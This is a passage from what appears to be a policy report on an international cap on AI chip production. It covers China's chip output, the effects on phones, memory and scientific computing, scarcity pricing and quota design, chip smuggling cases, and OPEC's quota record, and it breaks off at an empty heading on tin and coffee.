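Huawei's past growth falls within this range. The number of Ascend chips rose about 1.6-fold in 2025 and should rise 1.9-fold in 2026. Total computing power has grown more slowly in 2026 because an Ascend 950 has less computing power than a 910C. Foreign dies and memory supported much of this growth, so an outsider without them might not sustain it.

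Logic wafers could become the limit later. Making 20 million H100-equivalents a year, at 13 per wafer, would take about 130,000 wafers a month, far more than the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2027. If the yield rose from 35% to 60%, about 77,000 would be enough. China could therefore reach 20 million without EUV if it devoted nearly all of its advanced wafers to AI or expanded as much as its government hopes.

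China's stock of working chips would pass everyone else's only after its yearly output had. In the doubling case with a 20 million ceiling, the lag would be about a year if chips last five years.

The table also shows that if China stays outside the cap, a stricter limit means Chinese production passes it sooner. A ceiling that freezes the world's stock of chips, which appeals to people who want to stop AI progress, would give members the least time before they fell behind. A complete halt would leave China as the largest producer from the first day.

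Members could protect themselves by agreeing in advance to raise the ceiling if an outsider's output reached, say, a quarter of it. An outsider that started at 5% of the ceiling and doubled its output every year would reach that point in 2.3 years and match the ceiling two years later. Members could respond within those two years if they had kept spare factories in working order, but both sides would then be racing to expand production, though more slowly than without a cap.

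They could also try to slow China down. Their strongest remaining option would be to stop selling and servicing DUV machines, since they already withhold EUV machines and advanced HBM. According to UDN, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so ending sales would be slow to affect new memory factories. Ending service could affect existing ones sooner.

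Huawei also plans to work around its limits in lithography by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. American export controls mostly don't cover the tools for bonding wafers. Heat and yield make stacking much harder for an AI accelerator than for a phone processor. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

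### China inside the cap

If China joined, its factories would need the same licences and inspections as TSMC's. The agreement would also have to specify whether China's allowance was a right to make chips or to buy them. A large production quota would be of little use at first because China could not fill it, whereas a right to buy would let Chinese companies import better chips immediately.

Suppose world production is capped at 40 million H100-equivalents a year and China may buy or make 10% of that, or 4 million. This is close to its recent share, since Epoch AI's import data show that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. From 2028 through 2031, the allowance would give China 16 million H100-equivalents. If China stayed outside the agreement, could no longer import chips and doubled its own output every year from 1 million in 2028, it would have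 made 15 million by the end of 2031. A year later it would have made 31 million, compared with 20 million under the allowance. If its output grew only 1.4-fold a year, joining would give it more chips until about 2035.

On these assumptions, China gains from a cap that lasts a few years and loses from a permanent one unless its share rises. The United States would find a rising share harder to accept, but it might be less bad for the United States than a China that built everything itself. In the meantime, imports are valuable to China. CFR, an American think tank, estimated that importing three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

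Joining a cap would also reduce China's need for duplicate factories, though it would probably keep building some in case the agreement failed. Those factories would be the main verification problem, because inspectors could not check the factories' records against those of foreign suppliers.

### Whether a freeze would suit Beijing

The Chinese case against a freeze is that it would lock in an American lead. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so a quota based on past purchases would preserve a sevenfold gap. A freeze would also stop China's chip industry just as public money and record profits were allowing it to expand. Beijing's hostile response to the American executives' calls for a slower pace in September 2026 reflected the same suspicion that a limit would protect the American lead.

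The official mood in China about chips is confident. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the country's move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls, and who expect much greater breakthroughs within three years. If the Chinese government believes this, it has little reason to accept a cap now.

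The opposite argument is that the gap in computing power between China and the rest of the world will grow without a cap. Epoch AI expects the computing power of Nvidia's best chip to rise from about 7 times that of Huawei's to about 17.5 times in 2027, and Nvidia's yearly output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If production were capped at 40 million a year and China got a tenth, the rest of the world would add nine times as much computing power as China each year. Without the cap, Nvidia alone could add about 100 times as much as Huawei made with Chinese HBM, though imported chips would narrow the difference.

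This argument is strong for the next two years and weaker after that. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's disadvantage in usable high-bandwidth memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If its memory makers then kept expanding as in the optimistic scenario, Huawei's share would start to rise. The best time for Beijing to accept a freeze is therefore before its own industry grows quickly, which is also when it has the smallest share to bargain with.

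China may also care less about the number of chips than about how good its AI is. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models lag by only about six and a half months. It attributes part of this to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If China can stay that close with so few chips, a cap that froze the hardware gap would hold it back less than the 16-fold ratio suggests. But Chinese leaders could also conclude that they don't need a cap to keep up.

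## Effects on consumer, industrial and scientific computing

A production cap could make phones and PCs easier or harder to buy, depending on which manufacturing step governments limit. These products compete with AI chips for factory capacity, and in 2026 AI chips used so much of the memory supply that phone shipments had their steepest quarterly fall on record. Almost any cap would hurt scientists, because many of them use AI chips.

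### Where other products compete with AI chips

TSMC makes phone and PC processors, many networking chips and Nvidia's recent gaming GPUs using the same 3 nm and 5 nm process families as AI logic dies. Most car chips come from much older factories, but cars also need DRAM, the ordinary working memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make alongside HBM. An average car has about 16 GB of DRAM, and a self-driving car needs more than 300 GB, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026).

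| Product | What it shares with AI chips | Cap on finished AI chips or packaging | Limit on leading-edge wafers or EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs | advanced logic, DRAM | more of both available | fewer processors, and less memory if EUV is limited |
| Gaming GPUs | advanced logic, graphics memory | gain, unless the cap covers them | fewer cards |
| Cars | DRAM, some advanced logic | more memory | less memory if EUV is limited, most other chips unaffected |
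| Network equipment | some advanced logic, older DRAM | small gain | fewer high-end chips |
| Supercomputers | the accelerators themselves | lose | lose |

Halving AI chip output would free at least 18% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, or about 30,000 wafers a month. If phone processors measure 100 mm² and 80% of them work, those wafers could supply about 180 million phones a year. But phone makers in 2026 were short of affordable memory, not processors, so some of that capacity might go unused.

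A limit on all leading-edge wafers would leave fewer for other products, because AI companies can outbid everyone else. If governments froze the number of 3 nm wafers and AI's share still rose to the 86% that SemiAnalysis projects for 2027, other products would get about a third as many as in 2026. A limit on EUV machines would hurt phone and PC makers by restricting the supply of memory as well as processors, since memory companies use the machines too. Micron plans to use more EUV in its next generation of DRAM.

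MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It describe the spillover from monitoring AI chip production as "relatively small", because inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone chips made with the same process. That is reasonable for monitoring, which does not limit production. It probably also holds for consumer products under a cap on finished AI chips, but not under a limit on wafers or EUV machines.

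### How HBM displaced ordinary memory

A gigabyte of HBM takes up wafer capacity that could make about three gigabytes of DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). A press estimate relayed by TrendForce put the ratio at four.

TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18% of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 and will take 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. Its share of the bits they produce is only 8%, 9% and 13%. Those figures imply that HBM needs 2.5 to 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, slightly below Micron's ratio.

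IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) called the allocation of wafers a "zero-sum game", in which every wafer used for high-bandwidth memory is one fewer for phones or laptops. AI servers also add to the shortage by using ordinary memory and flash storage. Micron expected that in 2026 data centres would, for the first time, account for over half of the industry's demand for both.

By October 2026, memory cost device makers about four and a half times as much as a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Micron's accounts show that in the quarter to February 2026, its revenue rose 81% from phone and PC customers and 57% from car and embedded customers, compared with the previous quarter. It shipped fewer bits to both groups, so both paid more per bit. The largest memory makers were also cutting production of the older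 types of memory used in home network equipment and televisions, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), which left buyers of those types dependent on smaller Taiwanese suppliers.

Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier. In December, IDC forecast that they would fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to about 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC expected PC shipments to fall to 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the lowest total since 2005.

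People who buy cheap phones are worst affected. IDC (2026) expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 to ship in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. It reports that shipments of phones below $100 had already fallen by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. Apple's shipments, by contrast, should fall by less than 3% in 2027.

The forecasts for 2027 could be substantially wrong. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a fall of 5.2% in phone shipments and 8.9% in PC shipments. It now expects both to fall by about 14% that year. The research firm Counterpoint agrees with IDC about phones in 2026 but expects a decline of only 6% in 2027, half of IDC's figure, according to ETV Bharat's *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027* (2026).

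### What would happen if governments held HBM down

If HBM took half as many wafers as TrendForce expects at the end of 2026, other kinds of DRAM would get 89% of the wafers instead of 78%, a 14% increase. TrendForce relayed a press estimate that world DRAM capacity in 2026 is about 40 billion gigabytes. By that estimate, the freed 11% would be 4.4 billion gigabytes, enough for 550 million phones with 8 GB each.

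A cap at present output would not immediately free any manufacturing capacity for ordinary memory, but it would stop high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from taking more of it. If HBM's share of memory wafers stayed at 22% in 2027 instead of rising to 30%, there would be about 11% more ordinary memory than TrendForce expects.

Memory makers can move capacity from HBM to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce (2025) reported that some were already doing so as DDR5 became more profitable, and by early 2026 a wafer of standard server memory earned more than a wafer of HBM. At those prices, a limit on HBM would have cost them little.

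Phone and PC makers are less certain to get the extra memory, since cloud companies also want it and can pay more. A cap on finished AI chips would help them, because fewer accelerators need fewer servers and therefore less ordinary memory. A limit on HBM alone would encourage designers to use less of it in each chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering 8 layers of memory per stack instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, so the same supply could go into 50% more GPUs. Designers could also switch to GDDR7, the memory in new gaming cards, which AI chips are already making scarce. A tight HBM limit without a cap on chips could therefore make gaming cards harder to find.

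Prices would also take time to fall. IDC doubts that weaker AI demand would soon help PC buyers, partly because cloud companies have signed multi-year supply contracts, according to Windows Central's *RAM costs have "decapitated" the low-end PC market*. In November 2026, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would start falling in early 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if data-centre demand weakened further, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. A strict cap might lower prices sooner if it released memory makers from contracts for HBM that nobody could use.

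Part of the benefit could disappear over the longer term. Micron raised its investment plan for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to more than $25 billion as AI demand grew, and says it will adjust its spending to the market. If a cap removed much of that demand, Micron and its rivals would probably build fewer factories, eventually leaving less spare capacity for phone makers.

### Weather, medicine and physics

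Scientists use accelerators to simulate physical systems and to run AI models. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, has more than 40,000 AMD MI300A accelerators. Germany's JUPITER, which runs climate and other simulations, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Both chips belong to their makers' AI product lines, so a cap would cover them.

Weather services depend on GPUs for both conventional simulations and AI forecasts. Switzerland's has used them for its daily simulations since 2016, and the European forecasting centre ECMWF began running an AI model alongside its conventional one in 2025. AI forecasting needs little hardware. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 32 TPUs in about four weeks, and one TPU can then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Even if those TPUs had run at full speed throughout, the training would have taken about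 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the amount that MIRI's treaty would ban.

In medicine, researchers use GPUs to simulate how drug molecules move and to reconstruct the shapes of proteins from electron microscope images. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 11 days to train on 128 TPU cores. Software that reads medical scans often runs on a single workstation card. Physicists need far more hardware to calculate the properties of protons or model fusion plasmas. At CERN, the LHCb experiment uses several hundred GPUs to select in real time which collision data to keep.

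Existing supercomputers would keep running after a cap began. They usually last five to seven years, so laboratories would first notice a halt in chip production when they couldn't replace an old machine. Weather services would keep forecasting but might have to postpone finer simulations. The biggest losses would be in climate science, fusion and particle physics, where one project can occupy thousands of chips. Under a milder cap, the main danger is that AI companies would outbid laboratories with fixed budgets.

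Chip designers have already shifted their priorities from simulation toward AI. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need. Nvidia's H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but its newer Blackwell Ultra can do little more than one trillion. For scientists who need this precision, losing access to the newest AI chips would therefore matter less than it would have a few years ago.

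Knaan Harpaz accepts that a complete halt would disrupt scientific computing and cost trillions of dollars, but he doesn't divide that cost among the fields affected. His supporting figures concern stock prices and AI investment, which would probably account for most of the total, so his estimate is little help in judging how much science would lose.

### Exemptions and their loopholes

Governments could exempt chips for named uses, such as weather forecasting or medical research, but the exempt chips would be the same as the restricted ones. A weather service could rent out spare time on its chips, and an AI company could qualify by starting a drug-discovery project, as several have already done. Exemptions can also be large. When the Montreal Protocol's ban on the pesticide methyl bromide took effect in rich countries in 2005, the United States obtained "critical use" exemptions equal to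 more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Those exemptions shrank over the following decade as farmers found substitutes, but laboratories that need accelerators may have no alternative.

A reserved share for research is safer because it comes out of the cap instead of adding to it. Two percent of a cap of 40 million H100-equivalents would be 800,000 a year, enough for about 18 machines the size of El Capitan. Public supercomputing centres already award time through expert review and keep records of each job, so governments could send the chips there. But diverting 1,000 of those chips would be enough for a training run that MIRI's treaty would ban. Research also includes work on better AI methods, which a cap is partly meant to slow. The allocation rules would have to exclude that work explicitly, and reviewers would sometimes struggle to tell a better protein model from a better general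 method.

Chipmakers could instead sell versions that work poorly for large AI models. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. It released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, but within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. It then put a stronger limiter on other cards. Within months, mining software could run those cards at about 70% of their full mining speed, and by May 2022 it could run them at full speed.

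A limiter would be harder to design for AI than for Ethereum mining, because mining was one fixed calculation, while AI developers can rewrite their programs to look different. The rewards for bypassing the limiter would also be greater. Permanent hardware changes are harder to undo, but developers can sometimes work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, despite the slower links between those chips.

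The most promising restricted chip is one without fast low-precision arithmetic. A processor with only the H100's 64-bit circuits would train AI models at roughly a fifteenth of the speed the H100 reaches in the usual 16-bit format. Inspectors would have to check the design for dormant circuits that someone could switch on later. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, has no AI accelerators. It uses about 159,000 general-purpose processors, each with a Total Processing Performance of only about 200. El Capitan is about four times as fast on the standard supercomputer test using similar power, partly because it is four years newer. Processors like Fugaku's would suit climate and physics simulations, but weather services and biologists would still need some covered chips for their AI models.

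## Prices, scarcity profits and smuggling under a cap

A cap would make AI chips more expensive, because buyers would compete for a fixed number of them. The extra money could go to chipmakers, treasuries or companies that already own chips, depending on how governments allocated production rights. Higher prices would also increase the reward for making chips illegally or smuggling them.

### How far prices could rise

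The profit that comes from a limit on supply is called scarcity rent:

scarcity rent = (price − cost) × quantity

Under a cap, the margin between an Nvidia chip's price and its production cost includes scarcity profit as well as the return on design work and market power that the company earns without a cap. How much a cap raises the price depends on the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If e is the same at every price, the price is proportional to quantity to the power −1/e. Halving supply then doubles the price if e is 1 and quadruples it if e is 0.5.

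Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make. The table assumes a price of $35,000, the middle of the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave, and shows what would happen if a cap cut output from 1 million chips a year to 500,000.

| Elasticity | Price per chip | Total paid by buyers | Left after production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $35,000 | $35 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 2 | $49,500 | $24.7 billion | $21.5 billion |
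| 1 | $70,000 | $35 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 0.5 | $140,000 | $70 billion | $66.8 billion |

There doesn't seem to be a reliable public estimate of e for AI chips. A textbook rule suggests about 1.2 for the B200, because a company maximises profit by setting its price where e = price ÷ (price − cost). At that elasticity, halving output would leave total profit almost unchanged, at about $28 billion. But the rule assumes that the company can make as many chips as it can sell, and Nvidia often can't.

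Demand probably also becomes more elastic as the price rises. The Insider's *WP* reports that a Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that tighter American controls raise prices, but that demand becomes very low beyond a certain point. The $140,000 price in the table may therefore be too high. Over several years, buyers could also find ways to manage with fewer chips.

A cap at present output would also raise prices if demand kept growing. If the price elasticity of demand were 1 and buyers would otherwise have bought 2.5 times as many chips at the same price, the price would have to rise 2.5-fold.

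### What the shortages of 2023 to 2026 show

In 2023 buyers waited up to 11 months for H100s, and cloud companies charged as much as $8 an hour to rent one. By late 2024 TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity, waits were much shorter and some H100s rented for about $2 an hour. High prices had encouraged more production, which a cap would prevent.

Rental prices for Nvidia's AI chips rose again in 2026 after falling in the first quarter. Two reports of the same data give different figures for the rise since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while the Russian-language *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% and 54%. Both report that even the old A100 became more expensive to rent.

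Price levels are as uncertain as growth rates. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For Nvidia's newer B300, one tracker listed $7.19 an hour in late November (方, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, 2026), while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported $10.85.

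Even at the lower rate, a server with eight B300s would earn about $500,000 a year if customers rented it around the clock. Such a server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, so the owner could recover the purchase price in little more than a year, not counting electricity and the building. Nvidia could probably charge more than it does, so part of the scarcity rent already goes to the buyers it chooses to supply.

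Buyers who expect rationing also order more than they need. Chinese companies ordered over 6 million of the RTX Pro 5500, a card Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, although Nvidia could reportedly make at most 3 million in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which relays these Financial Times figures, says buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. A regulator should therefore be wary of using order books to estimate demand or set quotas.

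Companies can also hoard computing power through long leases. In October, a Chinese supplier offered 64 H200 servers on five-year contracts at 132,000 yuan a month each, a record for that model, according to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). Under a cap, such contracts could keep computing power away from newcomers for years.

### Free quotas, auctions, taxes and trading

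If governments gave quotas away, the holders would keep the scarcity profits. If Nvidia held the quotas, it could raise its prices while paying TSMC about the same for each wafer. If the factories held them, TSMC could charge Nvidia more. Buyers would pay roughly the same in both cases, because the number of chips determines the price. European power companies profited this way after 2005, when they received most of their carbon permits free and still added the permits' market value to electricity prices.

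Free quotas would give existing producers a reason to support the cap and to lobby against admitting new producers. They could also improve compliance, since a company with a quota worth billions has a lot to lose if the regulator reduces it. But the temptation to cheat would also grow. If halving output doubled the price, each extra B200 would bring in $63,600 above its production cost, compared with $28,600 now. If the regulator caught one illegal chip in ten, the fine for each chip caught would have to exceed $636,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

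In an auction, governments would collect most of the rent. At an elasticity of 1, a designer could pay up to $35,000 for the right to make one B200 and keep its present margin. Half of the world's present output equals about 8 million B200s a year, so the auction could raise around $280 billion a year. That would easily cover compensation for ASML, but the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would all have a claim to the money. Companies that had paid full price for their quotas would also have less reason to defend the cap, and less to lose if the regulator cancelled their quotas. Selling quotas several years in advance would encourage compliance, since a cheater could forfeit what it had already paid.

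A tax alone is a poor way to limit output when nobody knows the price elasticity of demand. If Nvidia passed a $35,000 tax on to buyers in full, sales of the B200 would fall by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5, 50% at 1 and 75% at 2. A tax works better alongside a quota, because the quota limits output while the tax lets governments recover some of the scarcity profits.

Trading would let companies that can make better use of a quota buy it from others. Whoever received the quota first would still get the scarcity profit, through the sale price. Trading could make a cap more attractive to China, which could sell any quota its factories couldn't fill. A large company might buy quotas just to keep them from rivals, so the rules should limit how many one company can hold and cancel those it doesn't use. The regulator could also use the market price to estimate how much a cheater could earn.

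### Whether a cap would enrich the largest buyers

None of these methods would capture the gains of companies that already own chips. With 40 million H100-equivalents installed and in constant use, each extra dollar of hourly rent per H100-equivalent would be worth $350 billion a year. Much of this would go to the big cloud companies, and governments would need a separate tax to recover it.

If Google received free quotas for its own TPUs, it could use those chips at close to production cost while its rivals paid the market price. Large buyers can also pay in advance, which small companies and universities often can't.

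The worry that a cap would enrich the largest buyers is justified mainly for companies that already own many chips or can get new ones below the market price. An AI company that rents most of its computing power would pay more, however large it is, and even a cloud company would pay more for each new chip. Auctioning quotas would remove the advantage of below-market chips if Google had to bid like everyone else.

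### Nvidia chips in China

China's black market shows how high prices can go when buyers have few legal alternatives. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan there in late 2025, over 8 million in June 2026 and around 22 million ($3 million) in late November, according to press reports collected in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Sellers in Shenzhen asked up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Freedom Bunker cites American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would put the Chinese price at 2.5 to 4 times the American one.

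These are asking prices, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* notes that some sellers may be scammers. It also reports an anonymous trader's claim that people in the business earned around $15 million a month. Nobody has verified this, but a markup of more than $2 million per server makes it plausible.

Older chips have become more expensive too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that prices for A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000. An H200 server cost over $900,000 in October, about three times as much as a year earlier, although Washington now licenses some H200 sales to China. American controls don't explain the whole premium, because Beijing is withholding approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

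Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are very rough. The Center for a New American Security put the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Court cases give firmer figures for parts of the trade. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). One of the three men charged pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The other two, one of them a Super Micro co-founder, have not pleaded guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

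If each server had eight GPUs and cost $300,000 to $500,000, the whole $2.5 billion would have bought 40,000 to 67,000 chips, less than 1% of the world's output in 2025.

Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, accusing him of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions that repeatedly involve Southeast Asian transit points and apparently legitimate companies.

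All of these cases involve diversion, in which a legally made chip ends up with a forbidden buyer. Diversion wouldn't breach a production cap, because the regulator would already have counted the chip. It would matter if the agreement also limited who could own chips or required owners to keep them in monitored data centres. Hidden production would breach the cap, but the Chinese black market is little evidence of how often that would happen. Diversion is likely to be the more common problem, as smuggling was under the ozone treaty, because it requires only a willing seller and a way across a border, while secret production requires wafers, memory and packaging.

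### The American rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in foreign data centres without bringing them into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. The US government released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

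The threshold is low for a commercial data centre, but 750 H100s running for about 16 days could finish a training run that MIRI's treaty would ban.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the Bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences unless the transaction involves only approved entities.

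Another part of the rule affects production more directly. It tightens the January 2025 presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled. If a chip's designer is not approved, factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The first effects of the US move to close off indirect access to AI chips were large. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). B300 rents rose by nearly 10% in China from mid-November, while American rents were about 7% lower in late November than in October. A worldwide cap would instead make chips scarcer everywhere.

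Some Chinese AI firms were trying to reserve foreign computing power before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

### How a regulator would notice leakage

Falling prices would give an early warning of violations. If a country's black-market price fell while its legal supply stayed the same, smuggled chips might be arriving. If prices fell worldwide while declared output was steady, someone might be producing chips in secret. But prices could also fall because demand had weakened or because owners were selling chips they no longer needed, as happened in November 2026. A fall would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

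Import and electricity records are better evidence of diversion. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 10 megawatts when they are running. If it drew only two megawatts, inspectors would have good reason to ask where the rest of the chips were.

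Tracking can also help detect smuggling. American officials reportedly hid trackers in some shipments of AI chips, and Nvidia requires Southeast Asian companies that want to become its cloud partners to use tracking software. Public purchasing records can reveal chips that have already arrived, and some Chinese institutions' records reportedly show orders for banned hardware.

Trackers and import records would not reveal chips that a factory never declared. To find those, the regulator would still rely mainly on counts of memory and packaging.

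## Why international production quotas held or collapsed

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite OPEC's oil quotas and American drug quotas as models for limiting AI chips. Both systems still exist, but neither has reliably kept output at a chosen level. Governments have also tried quotas on tin, coffee, memory chips and gases that damage the ozone layer. The limits on those gases worked best, but under conditions that only partly apply to AI chips.

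### Oil

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Every member has to agree to the quotas, and OPEC can't fine a country that pumps too much. It judges compliance mainly from outside firms' estimates, because members have reason to under-report their output.

From 1982 to 2009, OPEC's total output exceeded its quotas 96% of the time, and its nine main members overproduced by an average of 10%. Dibooglu and AlGudhea found in *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress* that most members overproduce in the medium to long run whether prices rise or fall.

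In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia acted as the "swing producer", cutting its own output to make up for other OPEC members' cheating. Gately (1986) calculated that demand for OPEC's oil fell by nearly 40% between 1979 and 1982, so the cuts had to be large. Saudi production dropped from more than 9 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.2 million in 1985, according to Bloomberg data published by the shipping news site gCaptain. The Saudis then gave up and roughly doubled their output. The average oil price fell from $28 a barrel in 1985 to $14 in 1986, according to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992).

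New quotas followed, but in 1988 OPEC was pumping over 20 million barrels a day against quotas of 15.06 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Won't Cut Production; Oil Prices Skid*. Part of the excess came from Iraq, which had refused a quota.

Economists disagree about whether OPEC's quotas restrain anyone. Between 1982 and 2009, changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in the main members' production. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this stronger evidence against the quotas than cheating, because OPEC could set quotas low expecting members to exceed them. Smith argues in *Inscrutable OPEC?* that standard statistical tests can barely distinguish a cartel from a competitive market, and he finds strong evidence of cooperation using his own method. Saudi Arabia has clearly held back oil at times, but the evidence that quotas make the other members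 do so is much weaker.

Recent production totals overstate how closely members of OPEC+, the wider group that includes Russia, kept to their quotas. In January 2026 the 18 members with targets produced 36.33 million barrels a day against a combined target of 36.32 million. But country figures in the *Oil Market Report* (2026), a monthly survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA), show that some members exceeded their targets by about 660,000 barrels a day in total, while others fell short by about the same amount. Russia, which was under sanctions, had the largest shortfall. According to *OPEC's discipline sets tone for 2026* (ul-Haq and Hickin, 2026), Kazakhstan fully met its quota in December only because its output fell involuntarily.

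OPEC+ asks members that overproduce to compensate with later cuts. Six countries exceeded their targets by an average of 252,000 barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025 (Argus Media, *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans*, 2025). In January 2026 four countries promised to raise their compensating cuts from 267,000 barrels a day to 829,000 by June (Gnana, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*, 2026). The war with Iran then made it almost impossible to judge whether countries were keeping these promises. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz prevented Gulf producers from exporting normally, and by July, according to the IEA, Iraq was producing 1.5 million barrels a day below its target.

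The United Arab Emirates, one of OPEC's largest members, left in May 2026 because of a dispute about quotas. It had paid for new capacity that its quota didn't let it use. It could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, but its quota was just under 3.5 million. In 2025 it used only 66% of its capacity, compared with 77% in Saudi Arabia and 84% in Kuwait (Connelly 2026, *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?*).

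OPEC+ is now trying to base quotas on independent estimates of capacity, most of them by the Dallas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton. Iraq already disputes the estimate of its capacity, 4.92 million barrels a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). In late November the group adopted the estimates as a reference but postponed its decision on new output levels until June 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026).

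### Tin and coffee

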